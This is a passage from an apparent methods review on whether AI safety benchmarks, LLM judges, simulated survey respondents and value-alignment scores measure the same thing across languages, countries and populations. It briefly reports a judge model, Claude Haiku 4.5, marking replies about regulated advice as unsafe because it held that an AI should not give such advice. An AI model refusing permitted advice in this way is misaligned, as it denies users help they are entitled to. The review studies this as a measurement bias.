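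Many of the systems are also closely related. The OpenAI group includes three releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo and three sizes each of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The Anthropic group counts Claude Opus 4 twice, once with extended reasoning and once without. If a quirk in training makes one system misread a prompt, related systems may misread it too, and a fault in one product line can look like a trait of all the developer's systems.

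Standard tests assume that different systems' answers are independent once their latent values are taken into account. If the answers of 21 systems to a prompt still correlate at .5, their average is about as informative as that of two independent systems, since $21/(1 + 20 \times .5) = 1.9$. Stewart and colleagues set their cutoffs by simulating systems without these correlations, and they acknowledge that relationships among systems from the same developer may have inflated the number of flags.

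Zhang and colleagues' 61 configurations come from only 16 systems, most of them run at several randomness settings. Asking each prompt ten times measures those 16 systems more precisely, but it doesn't show how other systems would behave. Of the 22 configurations that were least safe in English, 16 were Grok and four were DeepSeek, so they represent far fewer than 22 independent cases.

Predicting results for a whole family of AI systems left out of the data is a harder test. Zhang and colleagues' full model did this less well than a simple table of how safe other systems had been on each prompt in each language. On a measure of how well each ranks safe replies above unsafe ones, the model scored .834 and the table .863. The model did better than the table when a language was left out instead.

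Desai and colleagues use the same idea to estimate uncertainty. They repeatedly draw whole families at random, instead of individual systems, and recalculate the correlations each time, so ten versions of one system don't count as ten independent pieces of evidence. However, resampling can't make up for families that nobody tested, and a comparison of two developers has only two families.

When the newest systems all pass every prompt, as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did in *AIR-BENCH Live*, the results cannot be used to estimate discrimination or DIF. Evaluators can analyse older and weaker systems instead, but the prompts may work differently for the newest ones.

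### Translated and locally written prompts

Some prompts stood out in MultiJail because they were mistranslated. Native speakers checked 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. The average $\tau$ was .58 for the poor translations and .13 for the good ones. Among the 50 prompts with the most extreme values, Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations, including a theft prompt that became a harmless request.

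Overall, though, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$. The native speakers also examined 30 prompts that had extreme values despite perfect translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some referred to institutions or slurs specific to the United States, while others kept their literal meaning but sounded less threatening in the new language. Thirty prompts are too few to show how common such mismatches are, but they suggest that a correct translation can still change what a prompt measures.

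*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by public AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, and human annotators judged whether the replies were acceptable. On average, 85% of one model's replies were acceptable and 74% of the other's. Scores were usually slightly lower in other languages than in English, but on privacy the best non-English score was higher than the English one by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other, so the effect of language on safety varied by topic.

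Differences between raters could produce differences between languages if some teams were stricter about privacy than others, because each institute annotated only one to three languages. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the replies, which is evidence against raters being the main cause. But the teams did not all rate a shared set of replies, so the study can't estimate each team's strictness, and two systems are too few for a differential item functioning (DIF) analysis.

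The Canadian team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese and judged the replies from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. A few prompts meant to test malicious use no longer served that purpose under Canadian law. Vij and colleagues conclude that evaluators should adapt prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally.

Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) started from local concerns in *Pluralis v0.1*. Teams in Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan wrote 2,377 prompts about hazards and taboos in their own societies, and translations brought the total to 6,448. Each prompt combines a short question with an image. One type of question is about packing a product that is legal in most countries but not in the traveller's destination. A benchmark written elsewhere and then translated would probably never include such a question.

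Each country's prompts are the same in English and the local languages, so evaluators can compare languages. One of the three systems tested gave unsafe replies to 17% of the Indian prompts in English, 46% in Hindi and 55% in Tamil. In Korea, the rate was higher in English (57%) than in Korean (46%). These figures are rough because most seem to rest on a few dozen prompts or fewer, judging by the fractions, and because the automated judge missed about two-thirds of the violations that people found in the safer systems' replies.

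The Korean team also wrote two direct translations of each prompt, one polite and one casual, and rewrote 150 of them with Korean vocabulary and realistic social situations. If the rewritten prompts draw out more unsafe replies than the direct translations, direct translation understates the risk. Parrish and colleagues report only one overall Korean score for each system, so this comparison has yet to be made.

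Comparing countries is much harder. The same system's result was 17% in India and 57% in Korea, both in English. The gap could mean that the system knows less about Korean hazards or that the Korean team wrote harder prompts. Fewer than 1% of the prompts appear in more than one country, so almost none could serve as anchors. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which also builds its prompts around particular countries, found that general language ability doesn't explain the differences in safety between languages, but it couldn't separate the effect of language from that of country.

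Psychometricians sometimes link two exams by giving both to the same people, which assumes that each person's ability is the same in both exams. The same systems answered every country's prompts, but using them to link the countries' tests would mean assuming that a system is equally safe in India and Korea. Whether it is equally safe is what the evaluators want to find out.

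## Language models as judges and simulated respondents

Language models now do much of the rating in alignment evaluations. GPT-5.2, for example, graded the 1.9 million replies in Zhang and colleagues' multilingual safety test, which were too many for people to grade. Some researchers also have language models fill in questionnaires in place of people. In both roles, the models are another population, so evaluators who compare or combine their answers with people's need the same evidence of invariance they would need when comparing two countries.

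### Nine language models on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol looked for that evidence with the ten-item hate speech instrument that Kennedy and colleagues built from human ratings. Nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered all ten items for up to 5,990 comments. The researchers first fitted the many-facet Rasch model to the language models' answers alone and compared the resulting scale with the human one.

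The two scales put the comments in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of .92), but the items matched less well. Those on respect, attack and insult are spaced similarly on both scales, while those on dehumanisation, violence and genocide are much further apart on the language models' scale. Greater consistency alone can't explain this, because it would have stretched the gaps between all the items.

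As on the violence item, the answer options on dehumanisation and genocide didn't work as increasing steps for the language models. The problem may lie more in the items than in the raters, since Kennedy and colleagues had already merged people's answers to the same three items into two options each. On the humiliation item, all five options worked in order for the language models, but people's answers worked better with three.

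Next, Sachdeva and Boudol put the language models on the human scale by fixing the comment scores and item difficulties at their human values and estimating each model's severity from 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people. All nine models flagged hatefulness more readily than the median person. GPT-OSS 120B's odds of moving up a step on an item were about 2.1 times those of a rater with a severity of zero, and GPT-5.4's were 1.2 times. In a larger set of 33 language models, more capable ones tended to flag hatefulness less readily (a correlation of .52).

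No single correction for severity would make the two populations comparable, because the difference depends on the item. When the researchers added a term for each combination of language model and item, 30 of the 90 terms were significant. All nine language models flagged more readily than their general severity would predict on the overall hate speech question, and they generally flagged less readily than predicted on dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

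Two comments illustrate the pattern. In one, the commenter swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65% of people called it dehumanising, but only two of the nine language models did. The other comment described violence against disabled people. About 88% of people and of language models called it violent, but 75% of people and only one language model said that it called for mass killing (the genocide item). Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that language models read the severe items more literally. If so, the genocide item measures a different construct in each population, because people may be using it to express how vile a comment is, while language models answer the question as written.

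The wording and layout of the prompt also affect severity. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the less capable language models significantly less likely to flag. MiniMax M2.5 became much more likely to flag when it answered the items one at a time (its severity fell from −.40 to −1.03). A severity estimate therefore applies to the combination of a language model and its prompt.

Severity also varied with the group a comment targeted, in 82 of 126 combinations of language model and group. All nine models had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims, and most had a lower one for comments about Jewish people. The models generally had a higher threshold for comments about gay people. The more capable models had a higher threshold for comments about Black people, and the less capable models had a lower one.

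These figures measure departures from the pooled human ratings, which aren't a neutral standard. Human annotators tended to judge comments about their own group more strictly. A language model's ratings could depart from the pooled ratings towards the targeted group's view or away from it, and these figures can't show which.

### Why agreement statistics miss these differences

A rank correlation is unaffected by differences in severity between raters. Krippendorff's alpha falls when raters differ in severity, but not when they all share a bias. On the overall hate speech question, the nine language models agreed with one another more than people did (an alpha of .86 against .66), but their agreement with the median person was lower than on any other item. Averaging the nine models' ratings would give a stable score that still contains their shared bias.

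Language models can correlate about equally well with human marks yet differ widely in severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human marks all fell between .47 and .56, but the strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart. On a set of English essays, the models' severities spread over 15–33% of the scale, whereas two trained people differed by about 1%. Replacing a judge with a newer version from the same provider shifted marks on the Brazilian essays by up to 133 points. A team that upgraded its judge halfway through a year could mistake such a shift for a change in the AI system under test.

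Skewed labels can also inflate agreement. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges assess the safety of the same replies in six languages. On replies about regulated advice and automated decisions, the judge Command-A gave the same verdict across languages 98.67% of the time, but its alpha was only .09. If a judge calls 99% of replies safe, two sets of its verdicts will match 98% of the time by chance, so the high agreement is almost no evidence of consistency.

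In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of these replies unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. The other judges were far less likely to do so. Haiku appears to have rated whether an AI system should have answered at all rather than the answer itself, and adjusting its severity wouldn't correct that.

People and language models may go wrong on different cases, even after a statistical model adjusts for how severely each rater scores. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate many-facet models to human and machine ratings of 1,600 news summaries, then measured how far each summary's ratings strayed from the model's predictions. With expert raters and the larger language models, human and machine quality scores correlated at .69, but the sizes of these deviations correlated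 at only .09. Noise in the deviations lowers the second correlation, but a judge's good overall correlation with people is still weak evidence that it will be reliable on the same replies as they are.

### The same reply in another language

Evaluators can test an automated judge for invariance more directly than they can test two groups of people, because they can give it the same reply in two languages. If the translation is good, the latent value is the same by design, and any difference in the scores comes from the judge.

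Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, ran this experiment with professionally translated replies in 23 languages. Four language models scored the replies from 1 to 5, and their average scores differed by about .4 to .5 points between languages. Hindi and Hebrew received the highest scores, and Italian, French and Spanish were among the lowest. Four reward models showed a similar pattern, giving higher scores to languages with a smaller share of web text (a rank correlation of −.81). Two more judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, also showed the bias. On safety material, their averages differed between languages by .63 and 1.28 points.

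Developers usually validate judges by checking how often they pick the better of two replies. As with people, a judge's severity cancels out when both replies are in the same language. One reward model picked the better reply 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But when Zhou and colleagues applied one cut-off to all languages, 23% of the English replies passed, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One reply that accepted the premise that free speech leads to hate speech scored −4.51 in English and was blocked, but scored 3.57 in Ukrainian and passed.

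A judge like this would make an AI system look safer in Ukrainian than it is, and a multilingual benchmark that used it would understate the safety gap between Ukrainian and English. The researchers suspected that judges give higher scores when they are less certain, and less predictable text did get higher scores. But the language still mattered after they controlled for predictability.

Other studies disagree about the direction. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, cite several that found lower scores for languages with less training data. In their own experiments, most judges favoured the English answer when the question was in English and the two answers were in different languages, a comparison in which a judge's severity toward one language doesn't cancel out. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports that Fu and Liu tested five judges in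 25 languages and found low consistency (a Fleiss' kappa of about .3), with the worst results in languages with little data.

Comparisons between judgments of an original text and of its English translation also give mixed results. In two comparisons reported by *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), the share of replies that GPT-4o called harmful rose after machine translation into English, from 49.3% to 58.7% in one and from 48.7% to 51.3% in the other. This is consistent with GPT-4o being more lenient outside English, though the translation may also have changed the replies. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found little difference for languages with plenty of data and a slight one for Zulu.

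The shift may also depend on the quality of the text. In *MuRating* (2025), GPT-4o scored the same texts in different languages from 1 to 10. Scores near either end of the scale were fairly stable across languages, but scores between 3 and 6 varied, so adding the same correction to every score would be wrong for most texts. These studies show that a judge's severity can change with language, but they don't support a general rule about which languages get higher scores, so evaluators have to measure the shift for the judge they use.

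### Simulated respondents

Some researchers ask language models to answer a questionnaire as a particular person would. A simulation that starts from that person's earlier survey answers is called a *digital twin*. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested twins on 17 decision tasks and found an average accuracy of 68–72%, but for most items the twins' answers correlated with their human counterparts' at less than .30. Twins' answers can be close to people's answers without correlating with them. For example, if people answer 3, 4 or 5 to a question and every twin answers 4, no twin is more than a point off, but the twins' answers don't show which people scored higher.

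The twins also did not show some human biases. When asked how many African countries there are, three of the language models gave the correct answer, 54, at least 92% of the time, despite an irrelevant number that might have swayed people's estimates.

Zhang and Ma then tested invariance on a personality questionnaire, using a network version of the test that replaces latent variables with clusters of related items. Some twins reproduced the five expected clusters and so passed the configural step, but none passed the metric step. More than half of the items had different loadings in people and twins. The twins' loadings were often higher, which means their answers fitted the theory of personality more closely than people's did.

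Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, gave GPT-4o-mini much less information, asking it to impersonate about 300 British people described only by features such as age and gender. They ran the usual steps on existing questionnaires about awareness of climate change and confidence with computers. The table gives the CFI at each step.

| Groups compared | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
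|---|---|---|---|
| Climate: people and simulations | .894 | .853 | .762 |
| Computers: people and simulations | .953 | .937 | .906 |
| Computers: simulated men and simulated women | .954 | .953 | .932 |

By the usual limit of .01, the computer questionnaire has the same structure for people and simulations but fails the metric step. The climate questionnaire doesn't fit well even at the first step. Yet people and simulations didn't differ significantly in their typical scores on any of its four subscales, so a researcher who compared only those scores would have called the simulation a success.

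The last row compares two sets of simulations, which came from the same program with a different gender in the prompt. Their similarity can't show that simulations match people, for example that simulated women answer like real women. The comparison also fails the scalar step, with a fall of .021, although Cipriani and colleagues describe the simulated data as fully invariant across gender.

They had more success when they developed two new questionnaires on simulated answers and then gave them to people. Both questionnaires reached scalar invariance. Simulation may therefore help researchers draft a questionnaire, even if it can't replace the respondents.

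Replacing human respondents with language models can produce effects that are absent from the human data. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 language models impersonate Lithuanian employees and scored how well the simulated data preserved six properties of the human data, such as correlations and reliability. The best language model scored .81. A simple statistical formula fitted to other employees' data scored .82, and the real answers of the employees being simulated scored .89. The simulated answers used a narrower range of the scale than the real ones. They also showed significant indirect effects, where one attitude influences another through a third, on four of seven paths where the human data had none.

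### Questions that point both ways

Researchers also give language models personality tests without assigning them a persona, to find out what the models themselves are like. Good tests include both *forward-keyed* items, such as "I worry about things", and *reverse-keyed* ones, such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a respondent who tends to agree with everything agrees with both.

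Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turned this into a test. Let $\theta$ be a respondent's trait, $b$ their tendency to choose high answers whatever the question, and $m$ the middle of the scale. Their average answers are

$$\text{forward} = \theta + b, \qquad \text{reverse} = 2m - \theta + b$$

The trait pushes the two averages in opposite directions, and the tendency pushes them in the same direction. If the two are unrelated, the covariance across respondents is

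$$\text{Cov}(\text{forward}, \text{reverse}) = \text{Var}(b) - \text{Var}(\theta)$$

A negative correlation therefore means that respondents differ mostly in the trait, and a positive one that they differ mostly in response bias. The correlations for the five traits in a 300-item personality test ranged from −.69 to −.82 among 20,993 people and from +.61 to +.81 among 56 language models. Five of the models gave the same answer to every item. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to response bias, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people.

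When a language model agrees with items regardless of their content, its personality profile depends on the mix of forward and reversed items. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything looks very anxious on a test with only forward items. On a balanced test, half the items are reversed and researchers flip those answers from 4 to 2, so the model scores 3 and looks average.

The percentages partly reflect how little the language models differed in their traits. If 56 models have similar personalities, even a modest response bias will account for most of the variation between them. The ten proprietary models were about as biased as the median person on two traits and roughly twice as biased on two others. Even so, the items mainly measure a trait in people and a response habit in language models, so the same score doesn't mean the same thing in both.

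### The dispute over human tests

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI systems unless they first show that the tests measure the same thing in AI systems as in people. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the device may show a number even though the arm has no pulse. Test designers estimate factor loadings from a particular human population, and those loadings may not hold for language models. The construct may not transfer either, since psychologists define personality by how people differ in the way they think, feel and behave.

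Similar average scores are weak evidence that a language model has the same personality traits as humans. In one human sample, average scores on five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. A language model that always gives the same answer would score 3 on a balanced test, where half the items for each trait are reverse-scored, so it can look human. An invariance test is more informative because a language model without the trait is much more likely to fail it.

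Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, consider invariance the wrong standard for simulations. Personality questionnaires often fail it between human populations, and one widely used questionnaire reached only the configural level across cultures. Bai and colleagues doubt that a simulation could resemble people more closely than people in different cultures resemble one another. They consider factor analysis too fine-grained for the field's current need, which is to tell whether simulations are improving. They instead check whether simulated personality changes with age as it does in human surveys, and find that the match improves when the prompt describes the person in more detail.

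The two positions partly address different claims, since Sühr and colleagues object to saying that a language model has a personality, which Bai and colleagues explicitly don't say. But a simulation that stands in for people in an experiment must still produce comparable answers. If two human populations fail an invariance test, researchers shouldn't compare their averages either, so that failure is no reason to exempt a third population. One study that Bai and colleagues cite found that full invariance was hard to reach across 12 countries, but that partial adjustments still allowed meaningful comparisons.

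Invariance tests can also show gradual progress. From the first step to the third, the CFI fell by .132 on Cipriani and colleagues' climate questionnaire and by .047 on the computer one, and researchers could track the number of items with different loadings from one language model to the next. The age curves also depend on invariance. They have the advantage that a constant response bias wouldn't change their shape. But if simulated answers respond half as strongly to a trait as human ones do, the curve will be half as steep even when the simulated trait changes correctly with age.

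Cipriani and colleagues' simulations matched people on several new questionnaires, including one that measures shame and guilt about using AI. This match is hardly evidence that GPT-4o-mini felt ashamed. The model learned from human writing, so it can reproduce the pattern of people's answers without having the trait that produces that pattern in people.

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop tests specifically for AI systems. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) built one for cultural values in *GYROval*, using scenarios with two defensible choices. They ran it on 20 language models and also ran a Russian translation on 11 of them. The models' ranking stayed broadly the same across languages, topics and assigned roles, but their scores could shift by more than 20% of the scale. A test built for AI systems avoids the comparison with people, but its users still have to show that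 a score means the same in Russian as in English.

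## Value surveys as a yardstick, and the dispute over whether invariance is required

Claims that an AI system holds Western or secular values often rest on surveys written for people. Researchers ask the system questions from the World Values Survey or the European Social Survey and measure how close its answers are to those of people in each country, usually calling the result a cultural alignment score. Any difference in how people in different countries use the questionnaire affects this score, and social scientists have argued for a decade about how much such differences matter.

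### How scale use gets into the score

In the European study by Wightman and colleagues, the score on a five-option question drops by .2 for each step between a person's answer and the system's. They asked the system each question 20 times, in English and without a persona, and used its most common answer. The human respondents had answered in their own countries' languages.

Suppose people in countries A and B hold the same view about a survey statement with five response options. Everyone in A picks 4. In B, the translation is worded more strongly, so everyone picks 3. One AI system answers 4 and another answers 2.

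| | People's answer | Score of the system answering 4 | Score of the system answering 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 4 | 1.0 | .6 |
| Country B | 3 | .8 | .8 |

Though the two populations agree, the first system seems to fit A better than B, and the second seems to fit B better than A. The translation also makes the systems tie within B. Unlike a rater's severity in a comparison of chatbots, this shift doesn't cancel out. The score ignores the direction of the distance, so the same shift brings people closer to one system and further from another.

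The spread of answers also affects the score. If a system answers 3, it scores .8 in a country where half the people pick 2 and half pick 4, but .6 in a country where half pick 1 and half pick 5. People in the second country may really be more divided, or they may just prefer the ends of a scale.

A system can also raise its score by answering near the middle of the scale. If people's answers are spread evenly over five options, a system that always answers 3 scores .76 on average, and one that always answers 5 scores .60. In the European study, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, the two systems that tended to answer at the midpoint, had the highest overall scores (.745 and .708, against .581 to .703 for the other eight), so their lead may be weak evidence about their values.

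### What the European scores show

Averaged over the ten systems, scores were highest in Scandinavian and central European countries and lowest in some Balkan and Baltic ones. The .09 gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was wider than any gap between groups defined by a single social characteristic. For example, Protestants and the lowest-scoring religious groups differed by .051, and people at opposite ends of a scale of how well they manage on their income differed by .039.

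When Wightman and colleagues tried to predict each person's score, country of residence alone explained 7.3% of the variation for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other systems. This was about as much as, or more than, 15 social characteristics explained together. The differences between countries barely shrank when the researchers reweighted each country to match the whole sample on those characteristics, so the countries' different mixes of people weren't the reason for them.

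Country of residence also determines which translation people answered and which answering habits they share. On a question with five options, a shift of .45 points away from the system's answer would produce the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria. The overall score would show that gap only if answers shifted away from the system's on most questions, and a general habit such as agreeing with everything would shift some answers towards the system's.

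The study contains two pieces of evidence against a general answering habit as the main explanation. First, people who choose extreme answers don't account for the core of the pattern, though they may contribute to it for the two systems that favour the midpoint. Second, the researchers repeated the analysis on 21 questions from a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which describe a person and ask "how much is this person like you?" For most of the systems, country explained much less of the variation on these questions, although a general habit should have affected them too.

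Neither result rules out problems with particular questions. For example, the full set asks people to place themselves between "left" and "right", words that may stand for different policies in Bulgaria and Sweden. It also asks about trust in the European Parliament, which most respondents help to elect but Israelis don't.

To reassure readers about comparability, Wightman and colleagues cite earlier work that found metric invariance for the Schwartz questions in the European Social Survey. But their score uses the level of people's answers, which requires scalar invariance, and the earlier result doesn't cover the questions on trust, climate change or gay rights.

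The World Values Survey has a weaker record. According to Wightman and colleagues, Alemán and Woods found in 2016 that its value orientations lacked even configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (Rudnev, 2016) describes an earlier attempt to test the survey's index of self-expression values. The statistical models didn't converge because the countries differed so much. Didenko and colleagues cite a later analysis by Sokolov of a related index, emancipative values, which covers support for autonomy, choice, equality and having a voice. Sokolov found that only the part about choice, which concerns matters such as abortion and divorce, was equivalent across countries.

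### When the system's answers depend on the form

AI systems' answers can be just as unstable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five AI systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from the World Values Survey and the polling organisation Pew. Without changing the meaning of the questions, they reversed the order of the answer options and, separately, changed whether the system had to reply with a number or with the text of the option.

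These changes often moved a system's answers, scored from 0 to 1, by more than .114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. On a four-point question, .114 is about a third of a point. Reversing the order of the options could therefore make a system appear to resemble a different country. The five systems are now old, so the size of the effect may not apply to current ones, but anyone using a survey can easily repeat the check.

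Khan and colleagues also revisited a claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The original study forced GPT-4o to choose between saving people in one country and people in another. When Khan and colleagues offered a four-point scale without a neutral option, it again appeared to rank the countries. With a neutral option, it chose "no preference" in every comparison. The forced choice may have measured how GPT-4o breaks ties rather than how much it values people's lives.

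GYROval, Didenko and colleagues' test for AI systems, uses 224 scenarios covering the two dimensions of the Inglehart-Welzel map. A system's score is the share of scenarios in which it picks the secular or emancipative option. The average score was .80 when systems judged someone else's behaviour but .57 when they acted as agents on a user's behalf. On the emancipative dimension, DeepSeek v3.2's score varied by only .07 between roles, while GigaChat 2 Max's varied by .46.

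The systems' ranking was more stable across the four roles. Kendall's W, which would average .25 for unrelated rankings, was .74 on the emancipative dimension and .51 on the secular one. The top and bottom of the ranking changed less than the middle, where one system moved from 19th place to 4th. Didenko and colleagues conclude that their test supports claims about the systems' rank but not about the level of their scores.

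A consistent bias towards options in one position can also produce a stable ranking. The emancipative or secular option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automated check could identify it, and the main test never swapped the order. A system that tends to choose the second option would therefore look more emancipative in every role, topic and language. Didenko and colleagues say that a pilot found no substantial order effect, but they have no record of how large the pilot was.

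GYROval has no human answers to compare with, so its scores can't show which country a system resembles. It also doesn't place the systems on the Inglehart-Welzel map, because a country's position there is a factor score from survey questions, while a system's score is a share of choices, and the two have no common unit.

### Comparing a system with each country's consensus

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, avoid some of these problems by analysing each country separately. They use cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology for finding the shared answers of a group when nobody knows the right ones in advance. It works in three steps:

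1. Calculate how strongly each pair of respondents' answers correlate over a set of questions.
2. Extract the main pattern in these correlations. People who fit it well get a high "competence" score, which means only that they answer like the group.
3. Average everyone's answers, giving more weight to people with higher competence. The result is the group's consensus.

The researchers did this for 12 World Values Survey topics in ten countries, and again for ten AI systems prompted in six ways to answer as people from each country. They compared the human and AI consensuses, and how strongly the members of each group agreed with one another.

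| Topic | Questions with the same consensus answer | Difference in agreement (systems minus people) |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 80–100% | +.17 to +.18 |
| Corruption | 80–88% | +.12 to +.23 |
| Science and technology | 36–48% | +.15 to +.20 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36–44% | −.31 to −.03 |

(The ranges run between the averages for five ethnically diverse countries and five more homogeneous ones. Agreement is the share of variation that the main pattern explains.)

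On religion and corruption, the systems gave the same answers as people but agreed with one another more than people did. On science and technology, they also agreed with one another more, but mostly on answers that differed from people's. An average distance score can't distinguish either case from a system that matches the country's variety of opinion.

Part of the extra agreement probably comes from the design. Five of the ten systems belong to the Qwen family, and each system appears six times, so the 60 sets of answers are far from independent. The number of respondents also matters. If everyone answered ten questions at random, the main pattern would explain about 19% of the variation among 60 respondents and about 13% among 1,000. The happiness result is harder to attribute to the design, because both effects would push the difference up.

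Analysing each country separately removes the need for Bulgarians and Swedes to use the scale in the same way, but an AI system answering as a Bulgarian still has to use it as Bulgarians do. If a country contains two camps with opposite views, the method finds a weak consensus, even though the two camps may still share a culture.

### Are values reflected in the answers or composed of them?

Political scientists who compare countries have a more basic objection to the tests. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (Welzel and Inglehart, 2015), Christian Welzel, who created the emancipative values index, and Ronald Inglehart argue that answers to the questions in an index needn't correlate among individuals. They judge validity by whether the country averages are linked to the things they should be linked to.

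This makes sense if the index is *formative*, meaning that its items make up the construct. A cost-of-living index, for example, includes both rent and food prices, even if rents rise while food gets cheaper. Factor analysis instead assumes a *reflective* construct, in which one latent variable causes the answers and therefore makes them correlate. If emancipative values are defined as support for autonomy, choice, equality and voice, then a lack of correlation among these in a given country isn't evidence against the index.

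Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, object that Welzel and his co-authors don't justify this formative view of values. Most theories describe values as something people have that shapes their answers to many questions. It is then puzzling when someone supports equality at work but opposes it at home, whereas under the formative view that person simply gets a middling score.

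An average alignment score is easier to defend as formative than a value index is, because nobody supposes that agreement with Claude about climate change and about obedience in children reflects one underlying trait. The score is a summary that researchers define by choosing questions, so unequal correlations between the questions are not an objection to it.

But a formative index still needs comparable components. A cost-of-living index can combine rent and food only if both are priced in the same currency. Similarly, if a translation makes Bulgarians pick a lower number for the same opinion, the alignment score will be wrong whether or not the questions correlate. Calling the score formative makes this error harder to detect, because the usual tests find odd questions by comparing them with the others. Researchers would have to check each question on its own, for example by asking bilingual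 people to answer both versions.

The choice of questions also matters more in a formative index. In a reflective scale, a researcher can replace one good item with another and still measure the same thing, but replacing a component of a formative index changes what the index means. In the European study, for example, country mattered far less for most systems when the researchers used only the Schwartz questions. Wightman and colleagues say that neither set of questions is more correct than the other.

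The statisticians Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke reach a related conclusion without giving up latent variables. In *Why Full, Partial, or Approximate Measurement Invariance Are Not a Prerequisite for Meaningful and Valid Group Comparisons* (2023), they argue that when items disagree about the gap between two groups, there are several reasonable ways to define the gap, and the data give no reason to prefer one. For example, of the four harm questions about the chatbot's fasting plan, the countries differed by .8 points on the refusal question and by 0 on the other three. A researcher who lets the refusal question differ between countries will find no gap, while one who averages all four will find a gap of .2. Finding no gap is right if the refusal question is faulty, but .2 is right if wanting the chatbot to refuse is part of what the researcher means by perceiving harm.

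Dropping every question that fails an invariance test changes what an alignment score measures. If questions about gay rights fail and researchers remove them, the score may still be useful, but it will measure agreement on everything except gay rights.

### Does the end of the scale cause the failures?

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, argue that many failures of invariance come from the arithmetic of survey scales, not from how people understand the questions. When nearly everyone in a country picks the same end of the scale, the answers vary too little to correlate strongly.

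Suppose two yes-or-no questions reflect attitudes that correlate at .5 in each of two countries. In the first country, half the people say yes to each question, and the answers correlate at .33. In the second, 95% say yes to each, and the answers correlate at .20. An ordinary factor analysis would give smaller loadings in the second country, so metric invariance would appear to fail even though people there have no trouble understanding the questions.

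Meuleman and colleagues reply that statisticians solved this problem with models for ordered categories, such as the graded response model. These models account for the fall in correlation between answers when most people are on one side of a threshold, and would recover the .5 in both countries. In their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert maintain that large differences between country averages on closed scales produce non-invariance as an artefact, and offer a mathematical proof.

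The example supports Welzel's objection to the ordinary test and Meuleman's position on the remedy. The remedy is limited, because if 99% of people give the same answer, hardly anyone is left from whom to estimate a correlation. It also doesn't always remove the failure. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (Kusano, Napier and Jost, 2025), which sides with Welzel, used a method meant for ordered answers to fit factor models to data from 30 countries. The data came from a questionnaire about whether people think their society is fair. Only the six countries with the most varied opinions reached acceptable scalar invariance. The models fitted badly in countries where people overwhelmingly called the system unfair, such as Serbia and Lebanon.

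Alignment scores don't rely on correlations between questions, so this arithmetic doesn't bias them directly. But the ends of the scale still hide differences. If a system and 95% of a country's people both "agree strongly" that climate change worries them, the score is close to 1, even if some of those people would have chosen a stronger answer on a longer scale.

### Can outside prediction replace invariance?

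Welzel stated his alternative in a reply that Rudnev posted as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016). He complained that researchers who put internal coherence first discard constructs that have strong "external linkages" with what they should predict. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues later concluded that non-invariance did not affect these links.

Kusano and colleagues carried out the most detailed demonstration. They hypothesised that people in well-run countries would see their society as fairer, and found a correlation of .60 between each country's average fairness score and independent ratings of its government. They then adjusted the averages with alignment optimisation, a statistical method for comparing many groups when some items work differently across them (the name is unrelated to AI alignment). The adjusted averages were less closely related to government quality and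 social mobility than the raw ones.

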